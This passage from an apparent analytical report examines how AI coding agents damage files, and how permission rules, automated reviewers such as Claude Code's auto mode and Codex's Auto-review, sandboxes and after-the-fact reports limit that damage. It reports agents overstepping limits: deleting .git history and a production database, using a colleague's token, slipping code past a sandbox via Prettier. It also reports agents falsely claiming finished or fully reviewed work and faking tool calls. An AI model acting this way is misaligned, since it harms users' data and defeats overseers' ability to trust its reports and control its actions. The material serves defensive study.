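*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on 290 public reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were problem reports that users had filed on GitHub. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the National Vulnerability Database, an American public list of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and checked its work.

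Of the reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any harm from it.

Among the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, the agent overwrote or corrupted files in 44 per cent, deleted them in 39 per cent and leaked secrets in 17 per cent. The harm reached beyond the project in 42 per cent of the cases where its extent was known. The other 58 per cent presumably stayed inside the project, where users most readily let an agent write. Where the reports gave enough information about recovery, 40 per cent of the losses were at least partly permanent, 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 per cent were easy to undo.

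In 31 of the study's reports, a prompt gave the user too little information for a sound decision. Some of these are also among the 80 reports that involved automatic approval. One example is a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but can run any code. Asking more often would not have helped these users much, because they needed to know which files the command would change and the prompt showed only the command.

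The study therefore proposes controlling commands' effects on files instead of the commands themselves. It presents YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's ordinary file storage. YoloFS keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, it saves a snapshot of the files and lists what changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS can also stop and ask when a command tries to open a file that the user hasn't yet decided about.

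To test YoloFS, the researchers prepared 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight and accepted the changes in the other three as part of the task. In one of those three, a setup script overwrote the project's settings, which the agent considered normal for an installation.

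YoloFS still held those changes back so the user could reject them, but this only helps if the user reads the list of changes carefully, and people may tire of such lists as they do of prompts. The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and completed about as many tasks. This is promising for reducing prompts, although Codex with its sandbox also averaged 0.4.

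### Why reports cannot give a rate

The reports don't show how many sessions the 158 confirmed incidents came from, so they can't be used to calculate how often agents do damage. The total could be one million sessions or a hundred million.

The number of harmful sessions is unknown too. Many people who lose ten minutes' work probably don't report it, while someone who loses a whole disk is much more likely to. In 8 per cent of the cases where the study could tell, the user never noticed the harm, and those cases are on record only because security researchers reported them. It is also hard to compare products using these reports. Claude Code accounts for 97 and Cursor for 37, but Claude Code may have had more users, or users who were more likely to post complaints on GitHub.

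The 80 reports involving automatic approval, 28 per cent of the total, are equally hard to interpret. Assuming each report represents one session, sessions with automatic approval were more than three times as likely as others to lead to a report if they made up 10 per cent of all sessions, but less than half as likely if they made up half.

Tests can measure how often agents overstep because researchers set the total number of runs. Qu and colleagues' full benchmark has 500 harmless tasks and about 7,500 runs across four products and six models. The share of runs with an out-of-scope action ranged from 0.2 to 27.7 per cent. The product mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1 per cent of runs in OpenHands, a coding agent that tends to ask before continuing, and in 27.7 per cent in Claude Code with permission checks turned off. *SNARE* (2026) used scenarios designed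 to bring out unauthorised extra actions and found them in 19.5 per cent of harmless tasks.

These figures also don't measure how often agents do damage in ordinary work. Each task in Qu and colleagues' benchmark contains a trap, such as a backup of passwords among files that the user wants tidied up, and most real folders probably contain fewer. When a person rechecked a sample of 50 runs, about a quarter of those that the automatic scoring had marked as overstepping had not overstepped. The tests are more useful for comparing products and settings than for estimating how likely a user is to lose files.

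### Limiting the loss

Some harmful actions will get through, and how serious they are depends on how far the damage can spread and what the user can recover afterwards. The table lists five common safeguards and, for each, a loss it does not repair.

| Safeguard | How it limits the loss | A loss it does not repair |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | restores a recorded version of a file | changes to files it does not track |
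| Snapshots | return a folder or disk to an earlier state | an email the agent has already sent |
| Backups | keep a separate copy of the data | work done since the last copy |
| Narrow credentials | limit which services and data the agent can reach | damage to the data they do cover |
| Sandbox | blocks access outside set limits | files deleted inside the permitted folder |

Version control is the most convenient of these for code, but an agent can delete the `.git` folder that holds the history. One of the 290 reports describes an agent that ran a deletion command from the wrong folder with its sandbox off and destroyed the `.git` folder, including at least 76 commits that the user had not yet pushed to a server. Codex's `workspace-write` sandbox would prevent this as long as the command ran inside it. A recent copy on a server also protects the history, provided the agent can't overwrite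 that copy.

Snapshots can cover files that Git ignores, such as large data files and local settings. However, a snapshot of one folder can't undo damage elsewhere, and restoring a whole disk may also discard work the user has done since the snapshot. Users can avoid most of that loss by taking the snapshot just before the agent starts and not working on the same files while it runs.

A backup has to be stored separately, where the agent's credentials cannot delete it. Qu and colleagues cite the case of PocketOS, where a Cursor agent erased the company's production database in 2026. The backup was on the same storage volume, so the agent erased it too.

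Narrow credentials are access tokens or accounts that allow only what the task needs, such as reading a database without changing it. An agent with a read-only token can't delete records even if it misunderstands its task. The protection fails if the agent finds a more powerful token. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the server rejected the user's token, but a nearby file contained a colleague's valid one. The models used the colleague's token in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, and the true tendency may be higher because in some sessions the agent never came across it. Narrow credentials therefore work best when the agent can't read broader ones.

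A sandbox limits how far damage spreads but does not undo it. It also blocks some legitimate work, including test suites and builds in several of the 290 reports. Many products then offer to rerun the blocked command without the sandbox. According to the study, repeated offers lead users to turn the sandbox off entirely.

None of the five can take back disclosed data. If an agent sends a file of customer records to the wrong address, restoring the file on the user's computer does not remove the recipient's copy. The owner can replace a leaked password, but customers cannot change their medical histories. Such data is safest where the agent cannot read it. If the task requires the agent to read it, the user can at least block network access. This also rules out an agent whose model runs on another company's servers, since the model receives whatever the agent reads.

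## Reviewing the actions that are not on the list

Even a carefully written allowlist won't cover every action the agent requests. The program can then ask the user, refuse, or send the request to an automated reviewer.

Asking the user about an unlisted action works best when the user is at the keyboard and has information the program lacks. Refusing all unlisted actions needs nobody's attention and gives the same result every time. That suits a nightly test run, where an unusual request probably means something has gone wrong, but it works much less well for repairing an unfamiliar fault, because nobody can list in advance every command the agent will need. An automated reviewer can handle an unforeseen command while the user is asleep, but it sometimes makes the wrong decision.

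A single session can use all three methods. In Claude Code's auto mode, deny rules block actions, ask rules prompt the user, and the reviewer handles most of the actions that no rule covers.

### How the list and the reviewer divide the work

Auto mode applies rules before the reviewer, so the rules determine which actions the reviewer judges. A user who wants to see every push can add an ask rule for `git push`, and Claude Code will stop and ask the user instead of sending the command to the reviewer. But the rule matches only the command's text, and Anthropic warns that it misses `git -C website push`, which pushes from another folder. That command would go to the reviewer, which by default allows most pushes within the project's own repository.

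Actions that match an allow rule skip the reviewer. If a rule permits a script with anything after its name, the agent can add an option that deletes data, and the command will run without review. Users can require review with the `classifyAllShell` setting, which suspends all their allow rules for shell commands while auto mode is on. The reviewer then checks every shell command except a few critical deletions, which Claude Code handles separately.

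The reviewer is most useful for limits that a pattern cannot express. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of plain-language instructions that Claude Code reads when it starts. Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce 16.6 per cent of these rules according to an automatic count, and the paper reports that even that figure is too high when compared with human labels. The count tended to include any rule that named a command or file, even if a permission rule could not express the rest of the condition. "Never commit secrets" is a typical example, since a permission rule can block the commit command but cannot inspect what the commit contains.

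In auto mode, the model that reviews the agent's actions also receives `CLAUDE.md`, so both models see an instruction such as "never force push". (A force push replaces the history stored on the server, which can erase colleagues' work.) Such an instruction is still weaker than a deny rule, because the reviewer has to interpret it correctly each time.

### Auto mode, step by step

Suppose a user types "clean up the pull request". The agent reads the changed files, tidies one, runs the tests and then tries to force-push.

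Reading the files needs no review because Claude Code has a built-in list of tools that cannot change anything. The list also covers searching, navigating the code and updating the agent's own to-do list. The edit needs no review because the file is inside the project. If the user has a narrow allow rule for `npm test`, the tests also run immediately. The force push matches no rule, so Claude Code sends it to the reviewer. It does the same with other shell commands, web requests and most file operations outside the project if no rule has settled them.

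The review has two stages. In the first, quick stage, the model answers only yes or no and is told to block the action if in doubt. An action that passes runs at once. If the model flags the action, it receives the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic chose two stages because careful reasoning takes time and money, and most actions don't need it.

In the March 2026 design, the reviewer received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Without the explanations, the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision by claiming, for example, that the user has already agreed. Leaving out the results keeps instructions planted in a web page or file from reaching the reviewer directly. When Anthropic tried adding the explanations and results, the reviewer became worse at catching overreach.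 Showing only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The omission limits what the reviewer can check. If the agent tries to cancel job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job in a list or made the name up. The reviewer can examine a script that the agent has just written, because the text is in the tool call, but it can't see the contents of a script that was already in the project.

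When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. If the agent delegates part of a job to another agent, the reviewer checks the delegation instruction first. The second agent receives that instruction as though it came from the user, so without this check its work would look fully authorised.

### What auto mode blocks and misses

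In March 2026, Anthropic published the reviewer's error rates on two sets of real actions. It used the first set, 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, to measure how often the reviewer blocked harmless actions. The second set contained 52 overreaching actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards.

| | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
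| Overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The slower stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to about 40, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the quick stage had caught. Anthropic accepted these misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. A more cautious company could reasonably choose differently.

The 17 per cent figure comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 30 per cent. The set also excludes any overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a model to detect too.

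In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. In the "clean up the pull request" example, the reviewer identifies the force push as destructive but treats the request as permission for it, although the user never mentioned replacing the history. In other cases, it treats one earlier approval as permission for later actions. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

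People rarely spell out everything they authorise, so a reviewer that demanded explicit permission for each step would block a lot of work they want done. Anthropic's current rules require precision only for dangerous actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, "you can force-push" does not lift the block on force-pushing, because the user must also name the branch. The permission then covers one push unless the user says it should last. A few blocks, including the one on sending private data outside the organisation, hold even if the user asks for the action.

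After a false alarm, the agent usually finds another way to do its task, which limits the harm. But false alarms may still be common among the blocks a user sees. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the March rates apply, the reviewer stops an average of 0.83 harmful actions and four harmless ones per 1,000. About four blocks in five would then be mistaken, and a user who notices this may start to overrule the reviewer out of habit.

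In a newer Anthropic experiment with 1,053 testers, the reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the planted commands and missed 11 per cent. This doesn't show an improvement on the earlier miss rate of 17 per cent, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the 52 actions in March came from real work in which the agent was trying to help. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer let through, so they would have been a poor second safeguard.

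The March figures also come from an older version of the product. At the time, the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5. Anthropic has since changed the rules too, for example by allowing pushes to the main branch. Either change could have raised or lowered the error rates.

### Codex's review at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, called Auto-review, has a narrower scope. Codex runs commands inside its sandbox without review and calls the reviewer only when it requests something that would otherwise need the user's approval, such as network access or a write outside the project. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes who approves requests but leaves the sandbox limits the same.

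The reviewer is another Codex agent, and it receives more information than its counterpart in Claude Code. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. It could therefore check the list of job owners before allowing the agent to cancel a job. But it also reads text written by the agent or an outsider, which Anthropic deliberately withholds from its own reviewer.

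Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. In their snapshot, the reviewer refused seven of the 720 requests. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, which left three stops. A reviewer that approved everything would cause even fewer stops, so the number of stops does not measure safety.

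In a March 2026 sample of requests that users had already approved, OpenAI found that Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent. This figure measures how often Auto-review agreed with users' approvals. If users approved some harmful requests out of habit and Auto-review approved them too, those decisions count as successes.

Seriously dangerous requests are rare in OpenAI's own traffic, so it measured misses on test cases that it had wholly or partly constructed. Auto-review failed to refuse 9.7 per cent of the cases of overeagerness, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. In cases with planted instructions, it missed 0.7 per cent of attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering raises the figure to 9.8 per cent. OpenAI says that the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases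 because it rated them as not serious enough to refuse, and that its researchers often agreed. Both companies have also tested their reviewers against deliberate attacks, and some succeeded against each reviewer.

Anthropic's figure comes from a few real incidents and OpenAI's from constructed cases, and the two reviewers judge different kinds of request. The figures of 9.7 and 17 per cent therefore do not show that OpenAI's reviewer is better.

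Auto-review also can't catch harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox, because it examines only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of an agent that inserts malicious code into the project's own copy of Prettier, a code formatter. Git often ignores the folder that holds such packages, so the change may not appear in its list of modified files. If the user's editor runs Prettier whenever a file is saved, the malicious code then runs outside the sandbox without triggering Auto-review.

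Running Codex with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review seems to be worse. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the user had given Codex full access with neither protection. The model tried to make the variable `HOME`, which normally names the user's home folder, point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. The `workspace-write` sandbox would block most of that deletion, because most of the home folder lies outside the project. Sottiaux doesn't say how many people use full access, so we can't tell from his statement how much the protections reduce the risk.

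### The comparison of flagged sessions

Tests measure how a reviewer handles selected actions, but not whether people who use a reviewer suffer less damage. Anthropic came closer to measuring that by comparing flagged sessions. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

The sessions came only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for how severe the harm was, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The percentages include only harm graded 7 or higher. Anthropic says manual approval did worse at every level of severity it tested, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of 7 as the cutoff.

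However, the users chose their own mode, and may have based that choice on the risk of the job. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but leaves it to check each command by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more production damage simply because they contain more production work.

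The flagging could also create a difference where none exists. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 20 of them. If the safety systems flagged all 20 harmful sessions in each mode, but 317 manual sessions in total and 833 auto mode sessions, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent. This might happen if the safety systems flagged every session in which the reviewer blocked an action. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either group, so readers can't check for this or judge how much of the gap is due to chance.

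Grading by a model adds another problem. The grader had to decide whether the user had asked for the harmful action, which is the judgment that auto mode's reviewer most often gets wrong. If the two models make similar mistakes, the grader will tend to decide that the user requested an action the reviewer wrongly allowed, and that harm will be left out of auto mode's total. Having people regrade a sample would show how serious the problem is, but the article reports no such check.

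Even if the gap is real, careless approval may not explain all of it. Broad allow rules, such as one for every `python` command, work in Manual mode but not in auto mode. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody reviewed, in which case the comparison is partly between a reviewer and a badly written allowlist.

The result is still some evidence that auto mode is not much more dangerous than ordinary manual use, because it concerns real work and is in the same direction as the result of the experiment with planted commands. But it is too weak to support the claim that switching to auto mode would more than halve a user's risk.

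### Do reviewers make hand-written lists unnecessary?

Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. According to Anthropic, Garner no longer depends on hand-maintained allowlists to develop software. Evan Magnussen, who manages its platform engineers, told Vorwerck that maintaining the lists had been tedious and that commands the agent joined together kept being rejected. A reviewer has an advantage here because it can judge a combination of commands that nobody thought to list.

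Garner still uses fixed limits, though. Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use deny rules for their most dangerous commands, including recursive deletions. Anthropic also still maintains a list of harmless tools for Claude Code. The companies have mainly stopped writing permissions for routine commands. Anthropic chose these customers for an article promoting auto mode, so companies that tried it and went back to lists would probably not appear there.

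OpenAI recommends keeping lists short instead of abandoning them. If Auto-review receives too many routine requests, OpenAI tells users to adjust the sandbox first, for example by letting the agent write to a neighbouring folder that it regularly needs. It also suggests narrow rules for commands such as `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests, and warns against rules that allow every `python` or `curl` command. Adjusting the sandbox is usually better, because an allow rule in Codex lets the command run outside the sandbox.

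The table compares a narrow allow rule with an automated reviewer.

| | Narrow allow rule | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | the same command always gets the same answer | the answer can change with the conversation |
| Cost | somebody's time to write and maintain it | model usage, which some plans charge for |
| Speed | immediate | waits for a model's answer |
| Typical error | allows a harmful use of a permitted command | misjudges what the user agreed to |

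A rule that is too broad causes the same mistake every time, but anyone who reads the list can find and correct it. A reviewer's mistake may depend on one ambiguous sentence typed an hour earlier, so correcting it for that case may not help with the next. If the reviewer returns no answer, for example because its server times out, Claude Code blocks the action, whereas an allow rule would have let the same command run.

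Speed matters mostly for commands the agent runs often. If a review takes three seconds and the agents in a team run the tests 400 times a day, reviewing every run adds 20 minutes of waiting. One rule for the exact command `npm test` removes that delay. A rule for a command the agent runs twice a week saves six seconds a week, which is too little to justify the time somebody spends thinking about it.

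When a reviewer is available, a long hand-written allowlist is hard to justify for everyday work. A few exact rules are still worth having for very frequent commands with limited effects. Deny rules matter more, because a reviewer that misses even one in ten overreaching actions is a poor safeguard for a production database. A complete list makes the most sense for unattended jobs with a fixed purpose, because whoever sets up the job knows in advance what it will need.

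## Reporting changes afterwards

When an agent acts under a standing permission, nobody sees the action before it runs, but somebody can still check it later. An after-the-fact report gives a person a record of what the agent did. It can be a single sentence at the end of a session or part of a company-wide database, but every form of report leaves something out.

| Form | What it contains | What it leaves out |
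|---|---|---|
| Agent's summary | the model's own description of its work | anything the model got wrong or did not mention |
| File diff | the lines that differ between two versions of the files | files Git does not track, and everything that is not a file change |
| Commit or pull request | a diff with a title and a description | the same, and usually the failed attempts along the way |
| Command log | each tool call in order, with its output | effects that a command did not print |
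| Central telemetry | selected events from many people's sessions | events nobody chose to log, and computers that do not send any |

Suppose an agent corrects a spelling mistake in a newsletter program and then runs the program to check it, which sends the newsletter to forty customers. The diff shows only the corrected spelling. The command log shows that the program ran, but if the program printed nothing, the log doesn't show that anyone received an email.

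### The program's records and the agent's account

Git computes a diff from the files themselves, and the program that runs the model's tool calls logs each one as it happens. Unlike the agent's summary, neither record depends on the model describing its work correctly. A pull request combines Git's diff with a description that the agent usually writes.

Agents' reports of their own work are often wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the records of those sessions. In 162 of them (37 per cent), the agent made at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. About one in five individual claims was unsound, judging by the error rates given for an automated detector.

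They also studied 339 false or unsupported claims that agents admitted after a user objected. In 69 per cent of these, the agent had overstated what it had achieved, often after doing some real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was meant to update had not changed. Another pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version.

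The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so the 37 per cent figure may not apply to private company projects. It could also be too low for the reports in the sample, because the researchers did not count claims they could not settle.

Agents seem to report their work less accurately when tasks are long and tedious. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files and report how they had done it. In 68 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In four fifths of those runs, it claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. The researchers used large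 file sets because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates are probably lower in everyday repairs.

Misreporting can be rare on small tasks. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave 14 combinations of model and agent program six short tasks, three times each. He counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and said almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most of the others never did. His scoring used fixed lists of phrases, so it would probably miss subtler errors such as a push to the wrong repository.

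*AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compared agents' final reports with the record of their work. All nine reports that the record did not support claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. These numbers are small, but they suggest that users should check claims of completion and can usually believe admissions that work is unfinished.

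The evidence on pull request descriptions is more reassuring, though it comes from an easier test. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions matched the changed code closely, slightly more so than people's did. But it measured similarity of meaning, so a false description can score well. For example, "Fixes the date function for leap years" is very similar in meaning to a change that attempts that fix and fails. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that agents write descriptions without human oversight and could therefore mislead reviewers on a large scale.

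Records need protection too, and a log is much more trustworthy if the program stores it where the agent has no write access. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. It found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

### Can a report replace approval?

With a report, the user can see what a command did instead of having to guess what it will do, as they must when a permission prompt asks them to approve `npm test`. Reporting also doesn't hold up the work. It can probably replace approval for many actions, but only if the report is complete, somebody reads it, and it arrives while the change can still be undone.

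A failure on any one of these is enough to defeat the purpose. Let *c* be the share of harmful actions that appear in the report, *r* the share of those that the reader notices, and *u* the share of those that the reader can still undo. The share of harmful actions that somebody puts right is then

*c* × *r* × *u*

If the report shows 90 per cent of the harmful actions, the user notices half of those shown, and 80 per cent of the ones noticed are still reversible, the user can undo 36 per cent of all the harmful actions. That is more than the 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands that people refused in Anthropic's experiment, but less than the 80 per cent that a careful user might have refused. Undoing an action is also worse than refusing it, because the action may have caused harm before the user undid it.

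Without a sandbox, nobody can be sure that a report on an allowed shell command is complete, because the command may make changes that the program doesn't record. If a test deletes a file in another folder, the command log may show only that the tests passed. The best remedy is to limit the agent to actions the program can record. A sandbox helps do this, and it also limits damage. If it lets commands write only inside the project, the program can compare all the project's files before and after the session and list every lasting change. The comparison has to include files that Git ignores, such as installed packages. If the sandbox also blocks the network, the commands cannot send anything out unseen.

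### Who reads the reports

Even a complete report is useful only if someone reads it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9 per cent of the 115 respondents said they manually review the agent's changes, and 67.0 per cent said they check its reasoning trace or logs. Of the 107 who answered the later questions, 57.9 per cent wanted a lasting log, but 42.1 per cent sometimes skipped or stopped reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee, describing a three-hour deadline, said "I'm not going to read anything".

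These are self-reports, and they don't show how carefully anyone reads. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers found agents' code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Tests can pass even when a change is wrong, as all 225 did in the wrong-repository case.

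Public pull requests leave a better record. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub and found no recorded review for 61 per cent. Many of the rest had only other AI agents as reviewers, so about 84 per cent had no visible human review.

Agents may not be the main reason for that figure. The researchers also found that, within the same repositories, people took part in reviewing 30 per cent of agents' pull requests and 31 per cent of those written by people. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix something, compared with under 2 per cent on requests written by people. The data also don't show when someone reads a change carefully and accepts it without commenting.

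*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also found a modest gap. In an average project, 34.5 per cent of agents' pull requests and 30.5 per cent of people's were merged without human review. The paper notes that the result depends on whether the person who gave the agent its task counts as an independent reviewer or as the author, in which case nobody else may have reviewed the change.

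When people do review agents' code, they may spend longer on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code than with code written by people. The reviewers may have paid closer attention to the AI-generated code, or it may have needed more correction.

If nobody reads the reports, a model could read them first. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that agents produce more code than people can thoroughly check, and that OpenAI runs an automated reviewer on every internal pull request. The reviewer commented on 36 per cent of the pull requests written entirely by the cloud version of Codex, and 46 per cent of those comments led the author to change the code. OpenAI chose to let the reviewer miss some problems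 so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that is often wrong. OpenAI also warns that teams may start to treat a clean review as proof of safety. A model can help people decide where to look, but if they look only when it flags a problem, the user is again relying on an automated reviewer, this time one that acts only after the damage is done.

### Time to undo the change

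Some harm is done before any report can arrive, but most harm by coding agents seems to be repairable. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 16,118 episodes from real sessions in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 90.5 per cent, the only effects were extra effort or lost trust. The agent did damage that was easy to reverse in 1,361 episodes (8.4 per cent) and hard to reverse in 11. Five of those 11 affected something outside the project.

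Those numbers are encouraging, but they come from conversations, so they include only problems that the developer noticed and complained about. They would miss a password sent to the wrong server if the developer never found out. A model rated how severe the damage was, and its ratings matched those of human experts in only 64 per cent of the cases the experts checked.

How soon an agent should report a change depends on when the change takes effect. If an agent enters a wrong price in a file that a shop's website publishes at midnight, a report at six in the evening leaves time to correct it, but a weekly report would come too late. The same error in a draft that nobody will use for a month can be reported later. A report at the end of each session is a sensible default for edits inside a project, as long as nothing publishes them automatically.

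Reporting afterwards is not an adequate safeguard against disclosing private data. If an agent uploads a list of patients to a public website, *u* in the formula is zero, so even a perfect report read within a minute cannot undo the disclosure. It only lets the clinic take the page down and warn the patients. An action that could disclose private data needs a check before it runs, or a sandbox that makes disclosure impossible.

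### How OpenAI uses its logs

In May 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its own employees' use of Codex. Codex can export records of users' prompts, decisions to approve or refuse tool calls, tool results, the use of outside tools through MCP, and network requests that the company's proxy allowed or blocked. The records follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting such data, so a company can store them alongside its other security logs.

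A review starts when security software on an employee's computer raises an alert about something unusual that Codex did. The software records what happened, such as a process starting or a file changing, but gives little idea of why. A second AI agent then uses the Codex logs to look up the original request, what Codex did, who or what approved it, the results, and any relevant network decision. It passes its analysis to the security team, which judges whether the activity was expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or something serious.

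Security software might raise an alert that Codex has read a file of access tokens. The alert is probably routine if the log shows that the employee asked Codex to replace an expired token, but somebody should investigate if the employee asked for a change to a button's colour. The security software alone would show the same event in both cases.

OpenAI also uses the logs to see which tools people use and how often the sandbox blocks or interrupts the agent, which can help show where the rules need adjusting. It gives no figures for how many alerts there are, how many turn out to matter, or how often the triage agent is wrong. The process also depends on an alert, and a bad edit inside the project may not trigger one, so the code reviewer still has to find it.

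### A report for one session

The invented report below covers a session in which the user asked an agent to fix a failing date test. Standing permissions let the agent edit two folders, run the tests, install declared packages, delete temporary files and record its changes in Git. The project had no uncommitted work when the session began, and the program had taken a snapshot of its files.

| Part of the report | What happened | How to undo it |
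|---|---|---|
| Lost file | the agent deleted `tmp/dates.csv`, which Git did not track | copy it from the 14:02 snapshot, which expires on Friday |
| Outside the project | `npm ci` downloaded packages and wrote to the cache in `~/.npm` | `npm cache clean --force` empties the cache, but any code that ran during installation has already run |
| Failure | the last test run had 47 passes and 1 failure, in `timezone.test.js` | nothing to undo; the repair is unfinished |
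| Blocked | a deny rule stopped `git push` | nothing to undo |
| Files changed | `src/date.js` and `test/date.test.js`, in commit `a81f3c` | `git revert a81f3c` |
| Rule for edits in `src` and `test` | 3 edits | the revert above |
| Rule for `npm test` | 5 runs | no lasting changes found |
| Rule for `npm ci` | 1 run, which replaced `node_modules` | restore the folder from the snapshot |
| Rule for deletions in `tmp` | 1 file | the snapshot above |
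| Rule for `git commit` | 1 commit | the revert above |
| Agent's summary | "Fixed the date bug. All tests pass." | |

The program can fill in every row except the last from its own records. It has to match each action to a rule before running it, so it can list the rule that allowed each one, and it can find the changed files by comparing the project with the snapshot. The agent's summary comes last because it is the only unchecked part. Here the summary is wrong, since one test failed, and a user who read only the summary would have accepted an unfinished repair.

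Grouping the eleven actions by rule shortens the report to five rows and shows the user what the agent did under each standing permission during the session. A full report would link each row to the individual commands.

Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent making a claim state which version it applies to, the conditions under which it was checked, the record that supports it, and what remains unchecked. Under that rule, the agent could have written that it had changed the date function in commit `a81f3c`, that 47 of 48 tests passed, and that it had not found out why the time zone test failed. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether such reports help people make better decisions.

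The exceptions come first because the reader may stop at any point. Someone who reads only the first two rows still learns about the one file that will soon be impossible to recover. Salerno and colleagues concluded that more transparency does not always make oversight easier, because their participants gave up on logs and reasoning traces that were too long. They suggest making the important actions easier to find.

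Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether a code-review comment is worth showing, and it works equally well for the top of a report. The value of showing an entry is

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that checking an entry takes one minute and a false alarm uses up another minute's worth of the reader's patience. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a deleted file mattered, and noticing the deletion now would save an hour if it did, the entry is worth 18 − 1 − 0.7 = 16.3 minutes. An entry about a reworded code comment, with a 1 per cent chance of saving ten minutes, is worth 0.1 − 1 − 0.99 ≈ −1.9 minutes, so that change should appear only in the diff, where a reader can find it if they need it.

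The program can put exceptions first only if it recognises them. It can easily detect a failed test or a write outside the project, but it would miss the restaurant's changed telephone number from the earlier example, because that is an ordinary edit to an ordinary file. The change would appear under "Files changed", and the owner would find it only by reading the diff.

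## Setting and revising the list

A good report makes permission prompts less valuable, because the user can undo some of the harm that a prompt might have prevented. Whoever sets the list therefore has to weigh the time and attention that prompts take against the harm that only a prompt would prevent.

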